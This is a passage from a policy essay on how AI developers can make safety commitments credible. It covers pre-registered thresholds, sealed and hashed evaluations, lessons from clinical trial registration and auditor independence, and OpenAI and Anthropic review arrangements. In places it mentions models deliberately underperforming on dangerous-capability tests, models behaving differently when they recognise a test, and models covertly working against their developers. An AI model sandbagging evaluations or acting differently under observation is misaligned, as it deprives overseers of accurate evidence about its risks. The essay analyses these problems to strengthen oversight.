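| What happens | What the weak clause permits | What the model clause permits |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before launch, the model breaks into 9 of the 20 systems | Launch on time, after a meeting that finds the existing safeguards appropriate | Launch only after outside testers have tried and failed for four weeks |
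| The model breaks into 1 of 15 systems, and the other 5 runs crash | Launch on time, because the test found no clear danger | Repeat the failed runs, or meet the safeguard requirement first |
| The model breaks into 6 systems and its safeguards aren't ready, but testers can break into 8 with a rival's public model | Launch on time and say nothing | Finish the safeguards, or give 30 days' notice and use the exception for 90 days |

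The weak clause permits a delay in every case too, but later executives could launch in the same circumstances and cite the same sentence.

After the clear crossing, the company with the model clause will be at least a week late even if its safeguards are already finished. If the testers succeed on the twentieth day, the company has to repair the safeguards and begin another four weeks of testing. Its executives could overrule the officer and launch anyway, but they could not claim to have complied.

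The delay after the inconclusive test may be as short as three days, because the company can repeat all five failed runs at once. If the model breaks into none of those systems, its total stays at one and the officer may approve the launch. If it breaks into any of them, part 3 applies. The company with the weak clause has no reason to repeat the runs, because doing so could only change whether it can say that it found no clear danger.

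The rival's release makes the exception available, but a company whose safeguards are nearly ready gains nothing by using it, because the 30-day notice lasts slightly longer than the four weeks of outside testing. Only a company far from meeting part 3 would benefit from it. Whether the exception is available depends on how the rival's model performs with the rival's safeguards in place. If those safeguards had limited the testers to breaking into five systems, one fewer than the company's own model can break into, the company could not have used the exception.

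### What precision costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their meaning is settled. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle its meaning before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply each time.

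Precision is worth most when the same question comes up often. Suppose a company spends $3 million developing the 20-system test and $200,000 using it on each model. A vaguer standard would cost $300,000 to write, plus $800,000 per model for experts to argue about what it means. The test costs $2.7 million more at the start and saves $600,000 per model, so it becomes cheaper overall with the fifth model. If models outgrow the test after the third, the company never recovers the extra cost. Anthropic's fixed research tasks went from useful to nearly useless in about a year, so this is a realistic danger.

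Rules also fit some cases badly. A model might be poor at finding flaws in software but very good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords. It would pass the test in the model clause, and only the officer could hold it back. The clause can also be too strict, because it would keep a dangerous model from hospitals and power companies that wanted to use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

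People can also satisfy a rule's wording while neglecting its purpose. A company might train its model to do badly on the kinds of system the test uses, or hire testers it expects to fail. People can also neglect a rule's purpose without bad intent. Anthropic's first policy required thorough testing every three months, and the company later reported that the schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing more comprehensively or improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months.

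Commitments burden small companies the most relative to their size. Painter mentions a developer with about 30 people, all of whom might have had to stop their research to put the required security in place.

A looser standard is therefore better for dangers nobody yet knows how to measure, for decisions that come up rarely, and for the methods a company uses to protect a model. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future capability levels was "overly rigid", and attackers' methods do change too quickly for a fixed list. The company now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk.

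However, a court usually interprets a legal standard, whereas a company interprets its own. Who interprets a standard, and under what conditions, matters more when the wording is loose. Most of the model clause's other parts don't need a numerical threshold. A company that cannot yet measure whether a model could automate its research can still promise that a named officer will sign the reasons for releasing it, that revenue won't be one of those reasons, and that the company won't loosen the promise for a model already in training.

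## Fixing thresholds and tests in advance, and holding them in escrow

The model clause ties the company to one test and one score. Most companies run many tests on a model and then form an overall judgment, so they can decide which tests to believe after seeing the results.

Suppose a model is over a dangerous threshold and each of five independent tests has a 20 percent chance of missing it. A company that chose one test beforehand would wrongly clear the model 20 percent of the time. A company that runs all five and may rely on any of them finds at least one reassuring result with a probability of

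1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

A company can also use more tests to be more careful, so the problem arises only when it has not settled how to combine them. The table below assumes that each test also has a 20 percent chance of flagging a harmless model.

| Rule for using the five tests | Dangerous model cleared | Harmless model held back |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on one test, named beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| Clear the model if most tests do | 6% | 6% |
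| Clear the model only if all five do | 0.03% | 67% |
| Choose a reassuring test afterwards | 67% | 0.03% |

Real tests of the same model tend to share weaknesses, so the results of these rules would differ less in practice. If all five tests always erred together, every rule would give 20 percent. People can end up following the last rule without being dishonest, because those who hope to launch will look harder for faults in the tests that found danger.

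A company also chooses how to run and score each test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, used a different scoring method for each, and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Scoring the answers with a simple keyword check would have changed four of the study's five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

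The choice of test version can hide a model's improvement, as happened with a test of virology skills. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which each question had one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and the makers had not yet published their recommended method, so this is no evidence of cherry-picking. But a company that had both results could have reported only those from the easier version and truthfully said they showed no improvement.

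Finally, a company can choose among versions of the model. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research showing that companies tested up to 27 private variants on a public chatbot ranking before publishing the one that scored best. If ten equally dangerous versions each had an independent 20 percent chance of passing a fixed safety test, at least one would pass 89 percent of the time.

### What a company would register

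Pre-registration removes most of these choices by making the company record them before it sees any results. For a model release, the record would cover:

- which version of the model counts, or a rule for identifying it
- each test, with the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and the scoring method
- how the results combine into a verdict, and how to treat runs that fail
- what the company will do after each possible verdict
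- what it already knows from earlier tests of this model or its relatives

The last item matters because companies test models throughout training and may have a good idea of the final score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but readers should be told.

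*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, contains an example of such a record. In its invented sample text, a company has told the British and American government AI institutes which results would raise a model's risk rating. At least three of five conditions must hold, including the model raising novices' success by 30 percentage points and testers getting past the safeguards at least 40 percent of the time. Anyone with the list and the results can work out the verdict.

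Ideally, a company would register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, settings and thresholds in March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify, and then applied the plan to six models released later. An AI company could do the same for its next model, although the model may prove too capable for the tests, as happened with Anthropic's research tasks.

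The company also needs a procedure for departing from its plan, because plans contain mistakes. It should leave the original record untouched, publish the change with the reason and the date, and report what result the original plan would have given. Gringras did something similar after finding that one registered set of questions did not measure flattery as intended. Gringras added a better set in a declared addendum and kept the old questions as a control.

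Corrections must also apply to every result, favourable or not. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers who find a scoring bug disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed this requirement.

Unregistered evidence will often turn up too, as when a tester notices something strange. The company should be able to use such evidence, like the officer's judgment in the model clause, to hold a model back but not to clear one that failed the registered test. If the company thinks the test gave a false alarm, it can register a better test and run that. This takes time, which is one reason to choose the original test carefully.

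### Sealed tests

A public test plan has an obvious weakness: the developer can prepare for it. Escrow can prevent this if an outside body keeps the questions secret:

1. The outside body writes the questions and sets the score at which a model counts as dangerous.
2. It deposits both with an escrow holder, with a date and the terms for releasing them.
3. The developer freezes the version it plans to release before it sees any question.
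4. The outside body runs the test on that version.
5. The escrow holder compares the result with the deposited score and announces the verdict.
6. The outside body publishes the questions, or retires them if they are too dangerous to publish, and writes new ones for the next model.

Keeping test questions secret guards against different risks depending on what the test measures. If it measures how well a model refuses harmful requests, a developer that has the questions can train the model to refuse those requests and few others. If it measures dangerous skill, questions that leak into the training data by accident make the model look more dangerous, which the developer doesn't want. The risk is instead that the developer deliberately trains the model to do badly on those tasks, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives as a reason for keeping test content secret.

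Hiding the threshold is less attractive. It stops a developer from adjusting a model until it scores just below the threshold, but it also stops critics from objecting in time if the threshold is lax, and the developer can't plan its safeguards around it. Cruz and Aji recommend "surprise in content, predictability in rules". For a safety test, that would usually mean publishing the threshold and its consequences while sealing the questions.

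Sealed test questions are hard to keep secret once someone uses them, because most advanced models run on their developers' computers and an outside tester has to send the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives this as the reason testers ran o3 only on a "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and withheld the fully secret part. The tester could ask for the model's weights instead, but developers rarely share them.

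*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a pilot that kept both the test questions and the model's weights secret. The pilot used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The developer and the tester both check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and approve the code that will run. The developer sends in the model, the tester sends in the questions, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on.

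The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI tests, and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another private set. The pilot improved on an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute, which had used only public stand-ins (the old GPT-2 model and an open biology dataset).

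The testers still had to trust Google. They could not inspect all of its code, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this added trust and plan improvements. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. Google had already released the model, so no launch depended on the result.

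Even perfect secrecy would only prevent the developer from tailoring the model to the test questions. Someone would still have to check that the questions measure the danger and that the model on sale is the version the developer froze. The escrow holder must also be independent enough to announce an unwelcome result.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A company may instead want to keep its own document private for a while and later prove that the document hasn't changed. It can do this without a third party by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

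1. The company writes down its tests, thresholds and planned actions.
2. It adds a long random string to the document.
3. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes it somewhere dated that it cannot edit.
4. It runs the tests and makes its decision.
5. It publishes the document and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

In symbols, the company first publishes

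*c* = H(*document*, *r*),

where H is the hash function and *r* is the random string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out the two properties that such a commitment needs. It must be "hiding", so that *c* gives away nothing about the document, and "binding", so that nobody can feasibly produce a different document that fits the same *c*.

The random string is needed to keep the document's contents hidden. Suppose a competitor can guess all of the document except one number between 1 and 20. Without the string, the competitor could compute all 20 possible hashes and see which one matches. Adding the string means the competitor would have to guess it as well.

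A matching hash proves that the document existed when the company published the hash and hasn't changed since. The company could still have run the tests before publishing the hash, chosen unreasonable thresholds, or failed to do what the document required.

A matching hash also does not prove that there was only one document. Suppose a company writes five versions of its plan, which treat a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 systems, and publishes a hash of each in a different place. If the model breaks into five, the company can reveal only the version with a limit of 6, which does not treat the model as dangerous, and show that its hash matches. Hashes look like random characters, so outsiders cannot tell that the other four came from versions of the same plan.

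The company can rule this out by announcing, before testing, which single hash is binding for the model. A public register with one numbered entry per model would make that easy to check. The company should also promise to reveal the document by a fixed date, and outsiders should treat failure to reveal it as a failed test. Otherwise the company could stay silent after a bad result or say it had lost the random string. Leaving a copy of the document with an escrow holder also solves this problem, since the holder can reveal it if the company won't.

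Most thresholds contain no secrets, so it is better to publish them in plain words so that people can criticise them in time. Hashes are useful for the rest, such as details that would help an attacker. OpenAI, for example, says it decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If it doesn't want to publish those scores before testing, it could easily publish a hash of them, which would let outsiders confirm later that the scores were set in advance.

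Some AI researchers already work this way. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, froze and hashed its predictions and analysis code before each round and rechecked every hash at the end.

### What happened in medicine and psychology

Medicine has much more experience of fixing measures in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials with results published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 percent) did. All the later trials had registered their outcomes before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

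Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials, or about half, could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

However, registration wasn't the only thing that changed around 2000. General care for heart patients improved, which left less room for new treatments to add a benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent used a placebo in both periods. But they say their data can't show what caused the drop.

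The study is suggestive evidence for registration in general, but weaker evidence for registering before a trial begins. Twelve of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Their researchers registered them before publication but cannot have done so at the outset.

Registering a plan also doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared the outcomes researchers had specified before each trial with those in the published article.

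In 58 of the 67 trials, the article dropped, demoted or added outcomes without disclosure. Only 76 percent of the main outcomes appeared correctly as main outcomes. The articles also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing a standard that allows changes as long as researchers disclose them.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. For one trial, the team found three different sets of specified outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. That may have been carelessness, but it meant the trial's researchers could later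 point to whichever set suited them, as a company with several hashed plans could.

COMPare did not measure how often the switches made treatments look better, and some were probably harmless. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" because original plans can be wrong. That is a fair reason to change a plan, but not to leave readers unaware of the change. For AI companies, this means someone must have the job of comparing the registered plan with the release announcement, and a guaranteed way to publish what they find.

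Psychology journals have tried a stronger form, the Registered Report, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

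Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that ordinary publishing favours positive results and flexible analysis produces false positives. But researchers may also choose Registered Reports for different questions, such as whether a disputed finding holds up, and those studies would find fewer positive results under any format. If so, the gap overstates the effect of early review. Still, a 96 percent success rate is hard to believe, especially as Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that many of the field's studies have too little statistical power to detect the effects they look for.

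Medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, but an AI company testing for dangerous skills hopes to find none, and a poor test is likely to miss them. Registering a poor test in advance would only make its result look rigorous. The company should therefore also register evidence that the test can detect the dangerous skill. For instance, it could train a model to have the skill and show that the test detects it.

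### How much of this AI companies do

AI companies do very little of this. Gringras describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". As of December 2026, no leading company appears to have deposited a complete release rule with a third party or published the hash of one.

Reed and colleagues reviewed the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None specified concretely what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion about chemical and biological risk, even though doing so is less demanding than fixing thresholds in advance. The reports came out before this was part of the STREAM standard, so the companies weren't ignoring the standard. The 0.6 mark that Anthropic had published for its research tasks was a partial pre-registration for later models, but the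 company could still decide how much that one test mattered.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on testing AI for *Evaluation Cards* and included pre-registration in the resulting reporting framework. Their platform covers more than 5,800 models, but it relies on information that testers already publish, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. Cruz and Aji propose regular exams with sealed questions, frozen models and a published hash of the question archive, but they have not yet run one.

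Companies have some reason to hesitate before fixing thresholds. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic declined to set thresholds and safeguards for some worrying capabilities, saying it did not yet know what they should be. It thought later evidence might show that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary. Waiting is reasonable when nobody can measure the danger, but a company could still register when it will next decide, what evidence it will gather and what it will do if it remains unsure.

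### Commitments that nobody wrote in time

Because companies registered so little, some people have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. Companies would act as if they had promised to stop at the lines people would have drawn several years ago. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have called for a pause as soon as an AI system acted deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Recent models have done things that at least look like this. Under the proposal, companies would pause until safety researchers agreed on suitable protections and the companies had put them in place. They would have to pause even if it was unclear whether a model had crossed a line, since the possibility that a model is dangerous is already reason for caution.

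People get used to each new model and judge the next one against it, so behaviour that would once have caused alarm comes to seem normal. The proposal addresses this problem by fixing thresholds before anyone has a launch to defend.

In a retroactive commitment, the author chooses the threshold after seeing the result. A critic who knows what current models can do may remember only the thresholds those models have crossed, just as a company may remember only the tests its model passed. Suppose people in 2020 could plausibly have set 20 thresholds, and a harmless model had an independent 20 percent chance of crossing each. The probability that it would cross at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

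Some old thresholds may also have been mistaken. A high score on expert biology questions once looked like a clear sign of danger, but it has proved hard to interpret. New evidence like this is a good reason to move a threshold.

A fairer version would use only published thresholds, and would fix the rule for collecting them before anyone checked which ones models had crossed. It could take every threshold that leading AI companies published in 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's original rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk and Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace a junior researcher. For each threshold that a current model has crossed, the company would have to explain what it has learned since then that makes the threshold wrong.

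The companies' old thresholds would give outsiders a useful list of questions, but they are a weak basis for an automatic pause, because the companies never agreed to that use. The proposed condition for ending the pause is also loose, because safety researchers disagree about which protections are adequate and the proposal names nobody to decide when they have agreed.

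## Giving the decision to outside reviewers, boards or trustees

Even if a company fixes its thresholds in advance, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed them. At most AI companies, an executive does this. The alternative is an adjudicator, a person or body outside the company's management that decides whether the company has met its commitment.

Companies use the term "external review" for arrangements that give outsiders very different powers:

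- The power to see is access to the models, test results and internal documents behind a decision.
- The power to publish lets a reviewer tell the public what it found, including things the company dislikes.
- The power to judge compliance lets a reviewer rule on whether the company kept its commitment.
- The power to stop lets a reviewer hold back a release until the company has dealt with a problem.

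A reviewer can have the power to see a company's information, publish findings or stop a launch without having the other two. A consultant under a confidentiality agreement may see everything but be unable to publish any of it, while a board can stop any launch but may know only what managers tell it. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders reviewed its model even if they had no power to publish their findings or stop the launch.

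| Arrangement in late 2026 | See | Publish | Judge compliance | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Evidence about procedure | Not promised | On procedure only | No |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Nearly the whole report | Yes, except confidential details | Gives an opinion | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Not promised | Only if the company relies heavily on marginal risk | Only in the same case |
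| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety processes and some assessors' full findings | Not promised | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, data and records | Yes, with restrictions | Test safety claims instead | No |

### Anthropic's trustees and reviewers

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about the risks in it. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the safety policy, the trustees mostly receive information, but they also have influence outside it. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors.

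Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewers. The review they request may be private, however, and its findings don't give them the power to overrule the executives.

The trustees can withhold approval of a Risk Report only when an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. But the executives oversee the report and decide how much to rely on that argument. If the executives conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the trustees' consent. The approval requirement therefore creates a milder version of the pressure Karnofsky described under the old policy.

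If no one requests an outside review, Anthropic must commission one only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the second condition holds.

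It is unclear whether Anthropic now meets the capability condition for outside review. Its November announcement about the research threshold was based on its overall pace of progress, but the condition refers to a model. Anthropic could therefore read the rule as requiring or not requiring a review of its next Risk Report, although the trustees could settle the matter by asking for one.

Williams and Freund complained in early 2026 that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework" because so few things triggered an independent review. If the trustees use their new power, it will partly address this complaint.

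Once a review begins, the reviewers receive a version of the report with almost no redactions. They may publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version hide anything relevant to their disagreements with the company.

The timing is less favourable, because the executives have normally made their decision by the time the reviewers' comments are due. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

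The yearly procedural review is much narrower. It covers steps such as briefing the trustees and giving the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any of Anthropic's reviewers. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release.

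The main doubt about the committee is whether it is independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who has chaired the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The memorandum had required the Foundation to add one such director within a year. Directors on both boards must put the nonprofit's mission first on safety questions while also looking after a company that hopes to go public.

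The memorandum also requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources, and a coalition called Not For Private Gain has questioned whether it has done so. Part-time directors can't search training logs themselves. If they depend on the managers who want a launch to tell them about its dangers, they may rarely use their power to stop it. They need someone who can see the evidence and report to them directly.

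### The embedded assessments of November 2026

OpenAI's newest arrangement partly provides this. An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems.

Previously, OpenAI mostly gave outsiders early versions of models to test before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release. The paper adds that the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

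On 12 September 2026, after that incident, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already announced a similar plan. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
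| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and possibly its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

**Access.** Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. Its staff can read models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, and many records of earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

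Critics focused on the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

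Informal contact had become a sensitive subject by then. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee that they had followed the company's norms and that their former colleagues were now afraid to work openly with outsiders. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow assessors' access. This is one side's account of a dispute, and OpenAI did keep working with METR. But formal access is less useful to an assessor if employees think they could be fired for helping.

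Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and may screen them for security and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes disclosure rules and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone moves between the two organizations.

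Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the work to a contractor's and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire may well help make OpenAI's training safer, but that does not provide a check on OpenAI's decisions.

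The assessors have more freedom to publish than their predecessors. In contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the terms of the agreement were confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now explain the conditions they work under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

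Two restrictions could still keep a lot of information from the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Since many of the worst risks may arise before release, only the committee might see Transluce's most important finding.

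Transluce's terms give it no power to delay a release, and OpenAI has announced no such power for the other three. A finding could still cause a delay if OpenAI's managers took it seriously or the Safety and Security Committee intervened. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

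The programme therefore falls short of what Altman promised. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He finds the claim about the accord plausible and is glad that OpenAI invited credible assessors without being forced to. But a company that makes a strong promise and then measures itself against a weaker one is choosing its standard after the fact. The assessors' right to publish their terms made the difference visible within days.

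A week after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out what they would count as credible access in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Readers can therefore compare the pilot with a standard written before OpenAI announced its terms.

| Condition in the open letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | Met: no payment at all |
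| Unfiltered communication with the board | Largely met through the committee |
| Redactions only for listed reasons and a limited time | Not met: OpenAI may request removal of "other non-public information" |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Not met |
| Protection from retaliation, with secure funding | None announced |

Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more work and better terms. Their conditions are still reasonable, because each one removes a way for a company to influence what the public learns.

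### Why a reviewer may go easy

A reviewer chosen and paid by the company it reviews has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the work is worth $1 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of being hired again from 90 to 50 percent. Harshness then costs the reviewer an expected $400,000. Suppose also that a soft report has a 5 percent chance of coming to light and would then cost $3 million in lost reputation, an expected loss of $150,000. The soft report pays better. In general, leniency pays if

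drop in the chance of further work × value of that work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

The reviewer needn't be dishonest. Kunda's research suggests that someone who hopes to keep a client will find the client's arguments more convincing.

Economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator to move about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a new system:

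1. The factory no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Auditors typically reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

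Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives explained the false reports more than the auditors' character did.

Random assignment and the common pool reduced one side of the inequality by removing most of the reward for pleasing a factory, and the repeated measurements increased the other by making exposure more likely. In the invented example, raising the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 percent would raise its expected cost to $600,000, making honesty more profitable for the reviewer even if the company still chose who reviewed it. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

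AI companies follow little of this model. OpenAI chose its assessors and has generally offered outside testers payment that doesn't depend on their results. That rules out a crude bribe, but testers may still hope to be invited back. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but it doesn't forbid the company from paying a reviewer.

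METR, like Transluce, goes further by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which also support its own research. Refusing money therefore reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because access to unreleased models may be worth more to a research group than a fee, and the company can withdraw that access.

METR's record suggests that such a reviewer can still be tough. It publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey and later disputed whether Anthropic's models were below a warning threshold, and Anthropic continued to work with it. METR also has a reputation and donors to protect, so it has more to lose if it is found to have gone easy on a company. But nobody can tell what reviewers left out to preserve a relationship, because no one repeats a random sample of their work.

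The companies could copy the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Each would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would assign reviewers from a list of qualified organisations. A second organisation would rerun some of the tests and read a random sample of the same logs. Rerunning tests is fairly similar to remeasuring a chimney's emissions, but judging whether a safety argument is convincing is different because two honest experts may disagree. To check that judgement, the second organisation could look at whether the reviewer had considered the main evidence against the company's conclusion.

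Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories, which gave the factories a reason to care about an honest report. A voluntary fund would have no such authority, and a company could leave after a bad review. The companies could make leaving harder by paying several years in advance.

### Too few reviewers, and too many secrets

Karnofsky makes a fair point that few suitable outside reviewers exist. The field is small, and people move between organizations. Of the three employees OpenAI dismissed, one had been a founding member of Apollo and another had worked at Anthropic. A strict ban on past connections might leave no qualified reviewers.

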